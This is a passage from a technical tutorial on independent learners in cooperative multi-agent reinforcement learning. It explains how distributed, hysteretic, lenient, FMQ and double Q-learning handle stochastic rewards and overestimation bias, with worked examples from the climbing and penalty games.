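| 3 | (c, c) | 10 | 10 | c | c |
| 4 | (a, a) | 10 | 10 | c | c |
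| 5 | (c, a) | −100 | 10 | c | c |

In round 4 both agents learn that a can also bring 10, so a and c now have the same value in each agent's table. Both agents still prefer c, because they change their preference only when a new value exceeds the old maximum. If (a, a) had come before (c, c), they would have settled on a instead. Both pairs give the same reward, so either works as long as the agents choose the same one.

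The rule works because the highest entry for a state rises in every agent's table at the same step. By the equation proved above, this entry equals the highest entry for that state in the central learner's joint table, so it is the same for all agents. When it rises, every agent stores its part of the joint action the team has just played. The stored actions therefore always form a single joint action, one with the highest value found so far in the joint table. Lauer and Riedmiller proved this as their second result. As the joint table converges to the true values, the team's policy becomes optimal.

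An individual entry can rise for one agent and not the other. Suppose that in the climbing game the agents have already played (c, c) and (b, b) and now play (b, c), for a reward of 6. Agent 1's entry for b stays at 7, but agent 2's entry for c rises from 5 to 6. If agents stored their latest action whenever any entry rose, agent 2 would switch to c while agent 1 would keep its stored action. Amato summarizes the mechanism as storing the action that led to an update, which is correct only if "update" means a new highest value for the state.

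Matignon and colleagues word the rule differently. In their pseudocode, an agent keeps its preferred action until that action no longer has the highest value, then picks at random among those that do. The result is the same, because a preferred action is replaced only when another action's value rises above it. At that moment the new action is the only one with the highest value, so the random pick always selects it.

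In games with many steps, the preferred joint action may keep changing for a long time. Suppose that two joint actions both give a reward of 1 and lead back to the same state, with γ = 0.9. The first one the agents try gets the value 1. The second then gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and becomes the preferred one. If the agents return to the first, its value rises to 2.71 and it is preferred again. The preference can keep alternating this way as both values rise toward 10. The agents always switch at the same time, so their actions never mismatch.

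Exploration doesn't disturb the stored policy either. The agents still receive penalties while they explore, but a penalty changes neither the stored value nor the preferred action, so they can keep exploring at a constant rate without unlearning anything. For this reason, Matignon and colleagues consider the algorithm robust to the alter-exploration problem and list it among the methods that work with a fixed or a decreasing exploration rate.

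The rule depends on every agent seeing every step. Suppose agent 2's sensor fails in round 3 of the penalty game, so agent 2 misses the reward for (c, c). Agent 1 now prefers c. In round 4, (a, a) pays 10, which is a new maximum for agent 2 but not for agent 1, so agent 2 switches to a and agent 1 stays with c. Their preferred joint action is now (c, a), which pays −100, the worst payoff in the game. No payoff is higher than 10, so neither agent will change its preference again. Buşoniu and colleagues suggest that communication could remedy such differences in perception, for example by letting agents exchange state measurements or parts of their tables.

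### What the maximum discards

An own-action value of 11 shows only that the action led to 11 at least once, not whether it did so every time or once in a thousand tries. Losing this frequency is harmless in a deterministic game, because the frequency depends only on what the teammates did. Once they all follow the policy rule, they can produce the 11 every time.

The entry also doesn't show how low the action's other payoffs are. A row with payoffs of 11, −30 and 0 gets the same value as a row with 11, 10 and 10, although a mistake by the partner can lower the payoff by as much as 41 in the first row and only 1 in the second. In the penalty game, k never appears in either agent's table as long as it is below 10 and the agents have seen the better payoffs. An agent therefore has no basis for choosing a slightly worse but safer action. Ignoring the lower payoffs is acceptable only if the agent's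 teammates make no mistakes after learning ends.

The agents must also run the same algorithm. If agent 2 in the climbing game is programmed to play a once and then always b, agent 1 will go on preferring a and receive −30 each time it plays a, although b would bring 7. An averaging learner that kept exploring would soon learn that b is better. The game must also stay the same, for a similar reason. If the payoff for (a, a) dropped from 11 to 4 halfway through, both agents would keep the value 11 for a and continue to play it, missing the 7 available at (b, b).

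How often the 11 occurs does matter when chance affects the outcome, because no policy can then guarantee it. Amato describes the problem as agents being unable to distinguish randomness in the environment from randomness in their teammates' choices. He notes that learning the probabilities and taking an expectation could solve this, but each agent would then have to observe the other agents' actions.

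## How random outcomes and noisy estimates inflate the values

Distributed Q-learning can settle on the wrong joint action when even one payoff is random. Matignon and colleagues show this with the partially stochastic climbing game, which they credit to Kapetanakis and Kudenko. It differs from the climbing game only at (b, b), where the reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 7.

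| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 14 or 0 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The average payoff of (b, b) is still 7, so (a, a), at 11, is still the best joint action.

### Lucky rewards stay in the table

The first time (b, b) pays 14, both agents raise their entry for b to 14, and no later payoff of 0 can lower it. Agent 1's table ends up as 11, 14 and 5 for a, b and c, and agent 2's as 11, 14 and 6. Both agents therefore prefer b and receive 7 per round on average, although another pair of actions would give them 11. The rule for changing the preferred action doesn't prevent this. Both agents store b in the same round, when 14 becomes their new highest value, and they never replace it because nothing in the game pays more.

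While both agents choose at random, they play (b, b) and receive a payoff of 14 about once in 18 rounds, so the chance of seeing it within 50 rounds is 94%. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, distributed Q-learning rarely ended at (a, a).

The probability of the lucky payoff affects only how long the error takes to appear. If (b, b) paid 14 once in a thousand plays and 0 otherwise, its average would be 0.014, but the entry for b would still eventually reach 14. The agents have a 63% chance of having seen the 14 after 1,000 plays of (b, b) and a 99% chance after 5,000, so more data makes the estimate worse.

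The proof for deterministic games also applies to random outcomes if we treat each outcome as the action of an extra agent. In the example, (b, b, heads) then gives a reward of 14 and (b, b, tails) gives 0, so the game is deterministic. If there are finitely many outcomes and the starting values are low enough, each entry converges to the best value over all the other agents' actions, including the extra agent's. Distributed Q-learning therefore learns the correct values of a different game, in which the team can also choose how the coin lands. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) likewise attributes the overestimated values to the algorithm's complete disregard of low rewards.

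### Errors compound through the next state

In a game with many steps, the target includes the estimated value of the next state. Updating one estimate from another like this is called bootstrapping. An inflated estimate for the next state therefore raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it.

Take the smallest possible case: one state, one action, and a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability at every step, with γ = 0.9. The true value is 0. The maximum update is

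new Q = max{ Q, r + 0.9 × Q }

Suppose the estimate starts at the correct value, 0. A reward of −1 gives a target below the current estimate, so the estimate doesn't change. The first reward of +1 raises the estimate to 1, the second to 1.9, and the third to 2.71. Each +1 closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 10, where the estimate stops rising because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

An actual return of 10 would require a reward of +1 at every step forever, which has probability zero. The estimate approaches 10 anyway because the update ignores losses, so the rewards of +1 don't have to be consecutive. The estimate passes 9 after 22 rewards of +1, which take about 44 steps on average. The probability of getting 22 such rewards in a row is about one in four million.

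For a single state with the same reward distribution at every step, the final error is

(highest reward − mean reward) / (1 − γ)

The lucky reward is only 1 above the mean here, but the error is 10. With γ = 0.99, the error would be 100.

Random transitions can inflate the values even when the rewards are not random. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 10 one time in ten, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the action's true value is 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 0.9, but after one transition to the better state its entry is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

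### Noise without an upper limit

Rewards of +1 and −1 limit how high the estimate can go. Many kinds of noise, such as measurement error, are closer to a Gaussian distribution, which has no maximum. Suppose the reward at each step in the one-state example is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate again starts at 0.

Suppose the highest reward so far, M, is positive. The estimate Q then lies between M and 10M. It is at least M because the target in the step that gave a reward of M was M + 0.9Q, and Q was not negative. It is at most 10M because, as long as Q is no more than 10M, no target can exceed M + 0.9 × 10M = 10M.

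The growth of Q therefore depends on the growth of M. The expected highest of n Gaussian rewards is at most √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, so after two or more visits the expected estimate is at most

10 × √(2 ln n)

or, for a standard deviation σ and any discount factor, σ√(2 ln n)/(1 − γ). The bound is 30 after 100 visits, 43 after 10,000 and 53 after a million. This is slow growth, but it never ends, since a higher reward always arrives eventually. An estimate of 10 still rises whenever a reward exceeds 1, which happens in 16% of visits. An estimate of 20 rises in 2.3% of visits, and an estimate of 30 in 0.13%. The true value remains 0 throughout.

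### Starting values that are too high

Overestimation can also occur without randomness, because the maximum update never lowers a starting value that is too high. The error is largest when the penalties never end. Suppose the only action in a state always gives a reward of −1 and leads back to the same state, with γ = 0.9. The true value is −10, but an entry that starts at −1 stays there, which is 9 too high.

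An averaging update would correct the same mistake, though slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 1% of the error, so about 230 steps reduce it to a tenth.

A stuck entry can also keep the agent from finding the better choice. Suppose the agent could end the task immediately for a reward of −5. This is the best choice, because continuing for one more step and then ending is worth only −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. If the entries for both choices start at −1, they stay there and the choices tie. If they start at −10, they rise to −5 for ending and −5.5 for continuing, so the agent ends the task.

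In a pursuit game with penalties of −50, Matignon and colleagues start the entries at the lowest reward. This does no harm there, because a team that plays well can avoid a long series of penalties.

### Maximization bias in ordinary Q-learning

All the errors above come from the outer maximum in the update, which takes the larger of the new target and the old estimate. The target contains another maximum, over the actions in the next state, which ordinary Q-learning also has. This inner maximum causes a separate upward error called maximization bias.

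Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 only if both are low, so its average is 0.5.

The general result follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the mean. The maximum is a convex function, so

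E[ max over a of Q̂(a) ] ≥ max over a of E[ Q̂(a) ]

where Q̂(a) is the noisy estimate for action a and E is the expected value. A direct argument is just as short. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for any particular action, so its mean can't be below that action's mean, and this includes the action with the highest mean. If the estimates are right on average, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action.

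Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, first described this effect in Q-learning. They were looking at function approximators such as neural networks, whose predictions are never exact. If n actions have the same true value and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

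With γ = 0.9, this overestimate is 0.3ε for two actions and 0.74ε for ten. It is largest when the actions are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expect this to happen in navigation, where many moves lead to similarly good places. If one action is clearly best, noise seldom changes which estimate is highest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds in simulations that the bias falls sharply once the best action is worth one unit more than the others. For two actions with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.2, the bias is 0.11 if they are equally good and less than 0.0001 if their values differ by one unit.

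Small errors can make Q-learning fail on long paths. In a worst-case analysis with a reward of 1 at the goal, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that Q-learning should fail on a 60-step path with five actions per state unless ε is below about 0.0094. In one of their robot simulations, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the highest possible reward was 1.

Errors don't have to be random to inflate the values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers a state where all m actions have the same true value and the estimation errors sum to zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused the errors. The paper lists a changing environment as one possible cause, so an independent learner whose teammates keep changing their behavior is exposed to the same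 bias.

### A bias that fades and one that grows

With a table and suitable learning rates, maximization bias disappears in the long run, since ordinary Q-learning converges to the true values. The maximum update has no such correction. A single example can show both. An action with no reward leads to a state with ten further actions, each with a Gaussian reward of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, after which the task ends. The agent tries each of the ten actions N times and then updates the first action, with γ = 0.9. The true value of that first action is 0, and the expected estimates are:

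| Tries per action, N | Averaging update | Maximum update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 3.9 |

After one try, an action's average reward and highest reward are equal, so the two updates give the same value. With more tries, the averaging learner uses the highest of ten averages, which all approach 0, while the maximum-based learner uses the highest reward seen so far, which can rise but never fall.

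Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower bound on the bias of ordinary Q-learning in this kind of problem. For k actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ, it is

γ × σ × √(ln k) / √(π × ln 2 × N)

which gives 0.09 for the middle row of the table. Because N is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many tries. Convergence can therefore be very slow in practice.

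van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, gives a striking case. A simulated roulette player chooses among 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walks away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. The maximum update would do far worse. A winning bet on a single number brings a net $35, so the value of that bet would climb toward 35/(1 − 0.95) = $700 and stay there.

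Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, splits the error of ordinary Q-learning into the part above the true values and the part below them, and derives a separate bound for each. The bound on the part above can shrink more slowly. Because these are upper bounds, the errors themselves need not differ this way in every run, but Lee constructs examples where they do. The maximum update is the extreme case of this imbalance, since it removes errors below the true values and never corrects errors above them.

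### Double Q-learning

Maximization bias arises because the same estimates both select the best next action and supply its value. An action that looks best partly by luck is then credited with that luck. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and after each step it picks one of them at random to update. If it picks A, the update is

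new Qᴬ(s, a) = Qᴬ(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Qᴮ(s′, a*) − Qᴬ(s, a) ]

where a* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to table A. If it picks B, the tables swap roles.

In the example with errors of +1 and −1, table A still tends to select an action whose value it overestimates. But table B learned from different experiences, so its error for that action is as likely to be −1 as +1 and averages 0.

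Double Q-learning can also underestimate values. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and table A picks the wrong one in a fifth of cases. Table B's estimate of the chosen action then averages 0.8, although the best action is worth 1. Van Hasselt proves that this double estimate is never too high on average, and that double Q-learning converges to the optimal values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning. In the roulette experiment, it approached the true values much faster than Q-learning did.

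Neither method is best everywhere. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, compared the two on problems with 20 to 80 actions, all with a mean reward of 0. Q-learning's highest estimate was above the true value and double Q-learning's was below it, and both errors grew with the number of actions. (The number of joint actions grows much faster still, and *QSIM* (2026) derives a bound on the resulting bias.)

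The benefit also depends on how independent the two sets of estimates are. Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues built for neural networks, uses an older copy of the network as the second estimator. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that this copy remains correlated with the current network, so some overestimation persists. Their algorithm trains both estimators. It reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

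### Why a second table does not remove retained luck

Giving each optimistic agent two tables, as in double Q-learning, makes no difference in the partially stochastic climbing game. The game ends after one round, so there is no next action to select or evaluate, and the target is just the reward. The entry for b still goes to 14 because of the outer maximum, which double Q-learning does not change.

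The same is true in the one-state example with rewards of +1 and −1. If the agent keeps the maximum update but takes the next-state value from the other table, the update for table A becomes

new Qᴬ = max{ Qᴬ, r + 0.9 × Qᴮ }

With only one action, the agent cannot select the wrong one. Each +1 still raises the values in whichever table the agent is updating, each −1 still has no effect, and the values in both tables approach 10.

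A double estimator works because its two tables have different errors, which cancel on average. Under the maximum update, the tables eventually have the same error, because each keeps the best outcome the game can produce. Splitting the experience between them only delays this. If a lucky payoff comes once in a thousand plays, one table may record it long before the other, but given enough plays both will.

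The agents could instead drop the outer maximum and use the original, averaging form of double Q-learning. Their entry for b would no longer stay at 14, but they would again average over their teammates' choices. With a random partner, their value for action a would return to −6.33.

### When inflation changes the choice

Overestimation does no harm if it raises all the values by the same amount, because the agents' choices depend only on how the values rank. Suppose every payoff in the original climbing game varies by +3 or −3 with equal probability. Agent 1's entries become 14, 10 and 8 instead of 11, 7 and 5, so action a still ranks first.

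If only (b, b) varies, by +d or −d, the entry for b becomes 7 + d, which exceeds 11 when d is greater than 4. In the partially stochastic version, d is 7, so the agents choose b. Smaller noise, such as d = 3, would inflate the entry for b to 10 without changing their choice.

Matignon and colleagues also describe a fully stochastic version, where every cell has two equally likely payoffs. For agent 1, the figures are:

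| Action | Best average payoff | Highest single payoff | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| **b** | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| **c** | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Action a has by far the best average payoff, but lucky outcomes raise its estimate the least, and it ends up tied for last. In general, the maximum update favors actions whose payoffs vary most above their average.

Even if the noise is the same for every action, the inflation can differ because the agents try some actions more often than others. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the highest error is about 3.9 on average in 10,000 tries and about 2.5 in 100. An action tried only 100 times could therefore be better by 1 and still typically look worse than a current favorite tried 10,000 times.

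Bootstrapping carries these differences to earlier decisions. Döring and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two sides, each leading to a set of actions with random rewards. If one side has a slightly positive mean and little noise, and the other has a negative mean and a lot of noise, ordinary Q-learning can favor the noisy side for a long time. With different means and noise levels, double Q-learning can fail because it underestimates the better side. The maximum update would make the agent choose the noisy side permanently, because the inflation there keeps growing.

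Uneven errors also seem to matter outside such small examples. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, on deterministic Atari games and found large overestimates in some of them. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games.

This inflation differs from "optimism in the face of uncertainty", in which designers set high starting values to encourage exploration. Van Hasselt notes that overestimation can affect even actions the agent has tried many times, as in the roulette example. Under the maximum update, further tries can increase the overestimation but never reduce it.

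### Penalties from chance look like penalties from teammates

The maximum update discards low rewards whatever their cause. Suppose two robots carrying a load can take a short route over a wet floor or a longer dry one. The long route always gives a reward of 5. The short route gives 10, but in one trip out of ten the robots slip and receive −100 instead, so its average reward is 9 − 10 = −1. Their tables will show 10 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so the robots will keep taking the short route even though its average reward is lower.

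If the floor were dry and the −100 came from one robot trying random moves on a tenth of the trips, the same entries would be correct, because the robots could stop exploring and collect 10 every time. The other robot would receive the same rewards with the same frequencies in both cases.

In the partially stochastic climbing game, both causes affect the rewards in a single row. When agent 1 plays b against a random partner, it receives −30 a third of the time, 6 a third of the time, and 14 and 0 each a sixth of the time. To learn the correct value of 7, it would have to ignore the −30, which its partner can avoid, but average the 14 and the 0, because neither agent controls which of them occurs. It cannot tell from its own record that the −30 and the 0 should be treated differently.

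In a deterministic game where agent 2 has six actions instead of three, agent 1's payoffs for b could be −30, −30, 6, 6, 14 and 0. If agent 2 chooses at random, b produces the same mix of rewards as before. But the right value for b here is 14, because agent 2 can learn to play the action that yields it. While agent 2 plays at random, no rule that uses only agent 1's own actions and rewards can return 7 in the earlier game and 14 in this one.

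An independent learner can tell the two games apart only once its partner's behavior changes. If agent 2 settles on its matching action, b always yields 14 in the six-action game but still yields either 14 or 0 in the partially stochastic one.

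## Table-based updates that give low outcomes some weight

An agent that ignores every low reward overestimates random payoffs, but if it averages all its rewards, it gives up actions that need a partner's cooperation. Several algorithms therefore give low rewards partial weight, which may be fixed, grow with practice or depend on how often the best reward recurs. Two other methods, which are more demanding, keep the teammates' behavior fixed while each agent averages over random outcomes.

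### Hysteretic Q-learning

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), gave the Q-learning update two learning rates, a larger one for rises (α) and a smaller one for falls (β). After each step the agent compares the target with its estimate:

difference = r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

- If the difference is zero or positive, new Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α × difference.
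- If it is negative, new Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + β × difference.

These updates are based on the idea that an agent can make a good choice and still be penalized because a teammate made a mistake. The agent should therefore give less weight to a penalty for an action that has worked before, but not ignore it.

If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning, which averages outcomes. If β is zero, the estimate can never fall, as in distributed Q-learning. If α is also 1, this is exactly the maximum update.

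In their tests on single-state games, Matignon and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for rises and 0.01 for falls. An estimate then settles where the expected rises and falls cancel. For agent 1 in the climbing game, with a random partner, the estimates settle at about 6.7 for action a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. Their average payoffs are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so the smaller rate for falls is enough to move action a from last place to first.

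It is not enough for the partially stochastic version, where (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. If both agents keep playing b, the estimate Q settles where

0.1 × (14 − Q) = 0.01 × (Q − 0)

which gives Q = 1.4/0.11, or about 12.7. At that point a payoff of 14 raises the estimate by 0.127 and a payoff of 0 lowers it by the same amount. The estimate for b therefore stays above the 11 that (a, a) pays.

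Other rates don't solve the problem, because only the ratio of β to α affects where the estimate settles, and no ratio meets both requirements. To bring b below 11, β must be more than 27% of α. But with a random partner, agent 1 ranks a above c only if β is less than 20% of α, and agent 2 does so only if β is less than about 15% of α.

Hysteretic Q-learning overestimates values much less than the maximum update when high rewards occur by chance and are rare. If (b, b) gave a reward of 14 only once in a thousand plays and 0 otherwise, the estimate for b would settle at about 0.14 instead of 14. Frequent chance rewards still cause overestimation, and bootstrapping increases it. In the one-state example with rewards of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate settles at about 8.2, compared with 10 under the maximum update and a true value of 0.

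Exploring teammates still lower hysteretic estimates, but more slowly. In the climbing game for larger teams, 10% exploration pushes the average for action a below zero with four agents, while the hysteretic estimate turns negative only with 16. Matignon and colleagues found that the method needs exploration that fades over time, and note that such schedules are hard to set.

The right value of β depends on how random the game is, which the agents don't know beforehand. Wei and Luke tuned it for each of their test games. They chose 0.01 for the partially stochastic climbing game, but for the original they chose 0.0001, which makes the rule almost the same as the maximum update. Across all their games, the tuned values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.15.

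### Lenient learning

Lenient learning gives low rewards more weight over time. Early on, teammates are mostly exploring, so a low reward reveals little about an action. Later, when their behavior is more stable, a low reward is more likely to be due to the game itself. The first lenient algorithm, by Panait, Sullivan and Luke, worked only in single-state games. Wei and Luke extended it to many states as Lenient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning 2 (LMRL2).

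In the single-state version, each action has its own temperature T(a), which starts at 50. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent does the following:

1. If r is at least Q(a), it moves Q(a) toward r with a learning rate of 0.1.
2. If r is lower, it makes the same kind of update with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT(a))), and otherwise leaves Q(a) unchanged.
3. It multiplies T(a) by 0.995.

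The number θ controls how long the lenience lasts. On average, accepting a low reward with probability p has the same effect as a hysteretic rate for falls of p × 0.1. Lenient learning therefore behaves like hysteretic Q-learning with a β that starts near zero and grows toward α. For θ = 1, the following table gives this probability and the level at which an estimate of the 14-or-0 payoff would settle if the temperature stayed fixed:

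| Times the agent has used the action | Temperature | Chance that a low reward counts | Estimate settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2% | 13.7 |
| 250 | 14.3 | 7% | 13.1 |
| 500 | 4.1 | 22% | 11.5 |
| 750 | 1.2 | 58% | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 95% | 7.2 |

The level falls below 11 after about 550 uses. By then, the agents have had time to discover the payoff of 11, so switching from the maximum to the average can correct the estimate for b without hiding the value of a.

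If lenience ends before both agents prefer a, they become averaging learners and face relative overgeneralization again. An action's temperature depends only on how often the agent has used it, not on whether its partner has ever played the matching action. Each tenfold increase in θ delays the change to averaging by about 460 uses of the action. Wei and Luke set θ to 10 million for the original climbing game, 1,000 for the partially stochastic version and 10 for the fully stochastic one.

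Temperature also controls exploration. LMRL2 uses Boltzmann exploration with the mean temperature of the available actions, and once this mean drops below 2, the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. This switch to greedy selection protects a good policy from teammates' exploration after the agents have stopped being lenient toward low rewards. In one run of the fully stochastic climbing game without the switch, Wei and Luke saw both agents move from (a, a) to (c, c) at around step 2,500. The protection is imperfect because one agent may become greedy while the other is still exploring.

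In games with many states, the agent keeps a value and a temperature for every state and action. The target becomes the usual r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′), and the temperature rule becomes

new T(s, a) = 0.995 × [ 0.9 × T(s, a) + 0.1 × (mean temperature in s′) ]

If s′ ends the game, the agent multiplies T(s, a) by 0.995 as before. Without the extra term, early states would cool too soon, because agents often visit them more than later ones. An agent might then start averaging in an early state before it had learned what the later states were worth. Suppose T(s, a) is 5 and the mean temperature in the next state is 40. The update raises T(s, a) to 8.5, so the agent becomes more lenient in the early state.

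LMRL2 has no rule for choosing between equally good joint actions, so chance breaks the tie. In one run of the penalty game with θ = 10 million, both agents valued a and c at nearly 10 for thousands of rounds. Agent 1 then suddenly settled on a around round 6,500, and agent 2 followed about 250 rounds later.

Starting values that are too high again block learning, here until the temperature has fallen. Wei and Luke set the starting values to the game's lowest reward. Their alternative is to use the first reward as the starting value. This doesn't require knowing the lowest reward, but a lucky first reward then stays in the table until lenience fades.

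In *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, Yehoshua and Amato (2020) have agents record both the highest and the average reward for each action in each state. The agents use the highest reward in the Q-learning target for the first 10 to 20% of training, then switch to the average reward in a single step.

In the partially stochastic climbing game, Yehoshua and Amato expect b to fall from 14 toward 7 after the change, so that the agents switch to a and stay there. They do not account for the fact that the average for a includes rewards from the optimistic phase, when both agents preferred b. With ε = 0.1, a earned about −27.6 on average in that phase, so the agents' first updates of a after the change could drive them away from it again. The method is also optimistic only about the immediate reward. If a teammate's mistake leads to a worse state, the update includes that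 loss in the average from the start.

### Mixing the maximum and the mean by frequency

A reward that recurs whenever an action is taken is unlikely to be luck. Kapetanakis and Kudenko built on this idea in the frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ), which scores an action in a single-state game by

E(a) = Q(a) + c × F(a) × R_max(a)

Here Q(a) is the ordinary averaging estimate, R_max(a) is the highest reward action a has produced so far, F(a) is the fraction of tries of a that produced that reward, and c is a weight chosen by the designer. The agent uses E(a) instead of Q(a) to select actions.

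*A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2008) identified two weaknesses. The result depends on c, and the frequency can be too low when an agent discovers a high reward late. If an agent first receives the reward of 11 on its 100th try of action a, FMQ sets F(a) to 1/100, although the partner may only just have started choosing the matching action. The agent then needs many more exploratory steps before action a looks attractive.

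Their recursive FMQ changes both parts. The score becomes a weighted average of the mean and the maximum, which removes c:

E(a) = (1 − F(a)) × Q(a) + F(a) × R_max(a)

The agent updates the frequency after every try:

- If the reward is a new maximum, F(a) becomes 1.
- If it equals the old maximum, F(a) becomes 0.95 × F(a) + 0.05.
- If it is lower, F(a) becomes 0.95 × F(a).

They used a learning rate of 0.05. Each agent also keeps its preferred action until another action has a higher score, as in distributed Q-learning.

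Suppose the agents are playing (b, b) in the partially stochastic climbing game. The mean is 7, the maximum is 14 and the agents receive the maximum on half their tries, so b's score hovers around 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5. If (a, a) now yields 11 for the first time, F(a) becomes 1 for both agents and a scores 11. If b's score is below 11 then, the agents switch to a together. Without exploration, they would keep receiving 11, so F(a) would stay at 1.

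The margin is narrow because 10.5 is still well above the true mean. To compare the methods, let (b, b) pay 7 + d or 7 − d with equal probability, and suppose the agents play it repeatedly:

| Method | Value of b settles near | Exceeds 11 if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum update | 7 + d | 4 |
| Hysteretic, rates 0.1 and 0.01 | 7 + 0.82d | 4.9 |
| Recursive FMQ | 7 + 0.5d | 8 |
| Averaging update | 7 | never |

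Recursive FMQ tolerates twice as much noise as the maximum update, but if b's payoffs were 16 and −2, for example, b would score 11.5. Unlike lenient agents, agents using recursive FMQ can remain optimistic in a deterministic game for as long as they coordinate.

Matignon and colleagues designed recursive FMQ only for single-state games. It does not carry over directly to games with many states, apparently because the agent has to recognize when the same maximum recurs. This is easy if the payoffs are a few fixed numbers. With many states, the agent would have to compare targets, which include the estimated value of the next state, and that estimate changes during learning. Each time it rises, the target can set a new maximum and reset F(a) to 1, even though the team has not coordinated any better. If it falls, the old maximum may never recur. Gaussian rewards cause similar trouble even with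 one state because they almost never repeat exactly, so F(a) shrinks after each new maximum and the score drifts back to the mean.

A later algorithm, called SOaN or SOoN (for "Swing between Optimistic and Neutral" or "Optimistic or Neutral"), extends the mixture to many states. In *SOaN*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat estimate the probability that the team carries out the optimistic policy and use it to mix the values of distributed and ordinary Q-learning. According to Wei and Luke, the algorithm tracks one frequency for immediate rewards and a farsighted one for games where a high reward now leads to poor states later. Random outcomes can still inflate the optimistic part of the mixture because it comes from the maximum update. In *Explicitly Coordinated Policy Iteration* (2019), Hu, Chen and colleagues object that methods combining optimistic and average rewards require tedious parameter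 tuning in real applications.

### Joint actions as positions in a list

Lauer and Riedmiller (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the table of values for an agent's own actions with lists. As Matignon and colleagues describe the method, each position in the list stands for a joint action, and all agents must independently select the same position so that they can learn joint-action values without observing one another's actions.

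A simplified version for the climbing game has nine positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays** | a | a | a | b | b | b | c | c | c |
| **Agent 2 plays** | a | b | c | a | b | c | a | b | c |

Each agent knows only its own row. If both go through the positions in order, position 5 always produces (b, b). In the partially stochastic game, the rewards at position 5 are 14 and 0, which both agents can average to 7 without mixing in the −30 from position 4. Position 1 averages 11, so both choose it and play (a, a). The agents can also easily break ties between joint actions, for instance by taking the lowest position.

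The method has a convergence proof for stochastic games, but it gives up the main advantage of independent learning, which is that each agent stores values only for its own actions. With seven agents and six actions each, that takes six values per state for each agent, while a list covering every joint action takes 6⁷, or 279,936. Lauer and Riedmiller also developed a version with shorter lists, but Matignon and colleagues still consider it difficult to apply in large games with many states.

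### Fixed policies during long evaluation phases

Agents can keep their small tables if they alternate between learning and changing their behavior. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) divides time into long phases. During a phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning while following a fixed baseline policy, apart from occasional random actions. Because no baseline changes, the odds of each outcome stay fixed, and the averages become reliable if the phase is long enough.

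Their paper minimizes costs. In terms of rewards, each agent does the following at the end of a phase:

1. It identifies its best replies, meaning the policies that its Q-values rate as best, or nearly so, against the teammates' current behavior.
2. It scores its baseline policy by adding up the Q-values of the baseline's actions over all states.
3. It compares this score with an aspiration level, which is the highest score from a number of recent phases, less a small tolerance.
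4. If the score reaches that level, the agent usually keeps its baseline or moves to a best reply, and only rarely draws a new policy at random. If the score falls short, it draws a random policy much more often.
5. It resets its Q-values and starts the next phase.

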